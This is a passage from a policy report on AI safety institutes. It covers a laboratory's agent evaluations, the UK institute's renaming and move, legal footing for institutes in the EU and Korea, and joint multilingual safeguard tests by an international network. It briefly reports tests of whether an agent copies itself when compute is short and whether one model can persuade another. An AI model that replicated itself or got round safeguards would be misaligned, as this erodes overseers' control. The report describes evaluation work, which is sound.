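The laboratory published an update in February 2026 that focused on five of the areas and on AI agents. It introduced more complex hacking scenarios and tested whether one language model could persuade another. It also studied agents that gradually become less safe as they add to their own memory and tools, and examined whether an agent would copy itself when computing resources were short. The researchers also tested countermeasures, which makes the update more useful to developers than scores alone.

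The 2025 finding on hacking is out of date, as results for Kimi K3 and the leading closed models showed a year later.

A developer that sets the red lines and then decides which models have crossed them has an obvious conflict of interest, because it would stand to lose from a line that its own models were approaching. But the laboratory publishes its methods and its results for named models, so outsiders can dispute them, unlike the NIST centre's confidential results.

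The laboratory's assessments are not a condition of release. The compulsory checks come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which since August 2023 has required many companies that offer generative AI to the public to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Those checks have dealt largely with content, including political content, so a model could pass them and still be good at hacking.

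### What takes the place of an executive order

British ministers can reshape the AI Security Institute almost as easily as a US president can issue an order. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced in February 2025 that it would no longer be called the AI Safety Institute, and ten days later he wrote to the chair of the parliamentary science committee to explain the new name and its emphasis on weapons, cyberattacks and crime (Kyle, 2025). Parliament did not have to vote on that change, or on the institute's move in July 2026.

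The Institute for Government, a British think tank, warns that creating and dismantling departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and causes uncertainty for staff, businesses and research bodies. In the Lords, Lionel Tarassenko estimated that a new organisation takes 12 months to settle, the equivalent of "three generations of frontier AI models". The AI Security Institute moved as a unit and still published an assessment of Kimi K3 the day after the government announced its reorganisation, so the disruption was probably smaller than for the rest of the department. Support from successive governments, rather than law, has protected the institute so far.

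A statute is harder to change than an executive order, which a president can amend within a day. The European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and negotiators took until May 2026 to reach a political agreement. The amendments delayed some rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and others until August 2028, but the powers over general-purpose models took effect on the original date.

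Korea's AI Basic Act also gives its institute a legal basis, by authorising the science minister to operate a body for AI safety research. This is weaker than requiring the minister to operate one, since the minister could presumably run a much smaller institute without changing the law. The European statute is stronger because it gives developers obligations that somebody has to enforce.

A research contract offers a third kind of stability. The British department that hired the National Physical Laboratory ceased to exist less than four months into the contract, but a successor department normally takes over such obligations, so the laboratory can plan its work until 2030. The contract funds the laboratory and sets its task, but does not give it the right to see a company's model.

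### The international network and its joint tests

In November 2024, ten governments and regional bodies launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has no legal powers, and each member decides what to share.

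The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a first pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, partly to find out how differences in method affected their results. Singapore's institute led a larger exercise that tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, ranging from English and Mandarin to Kiswahili and Telugu. Translators prepared more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get past the models' safeguards. Both a language model and human reviewers graded the replies.

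Both the safeguards and the reliability of the automatic grader varied by language and type of harm. An unreliable grader can hide weak safeguards. Suppose a model gives 10 unsafe replies to 100 prompts in English and 10 to the same number in Telugu. If the grader catches nine of them in English and six in Telugu, the model will look safer in Telugu (6% unsafe) than in English (9%), although it behaves the same in both. Human graders who speak the language can catch these errors, but few institutes have enough of them for ten languages. A joint test lets institutes share graders at little expense.

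The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led work on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud, and the British institute led work on hacking. The participants focused more on how to run such tests than on ranking models, and studied, for example, how much an agent's results depended on its settings. This was a reasonable priority because governments can't compare institutes' results until they know how much of the difference comes from how each one tests.

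These exercises avoid the most dangerous subjects. Ten members cannot easily share a test that contains weapon-design secrets, or an unreleased model that a company has lent to only one of them. Two governments with long-standing security ties are more likely to do sensitive work together, as the American and British institutes did when they assessed Kimi K3.

China does not belong to the network. A group of Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign institutes. Network members can test Chinese open-weight models after public release, but to test them earlier, members would need the developer's agreement and probably Beijing's.
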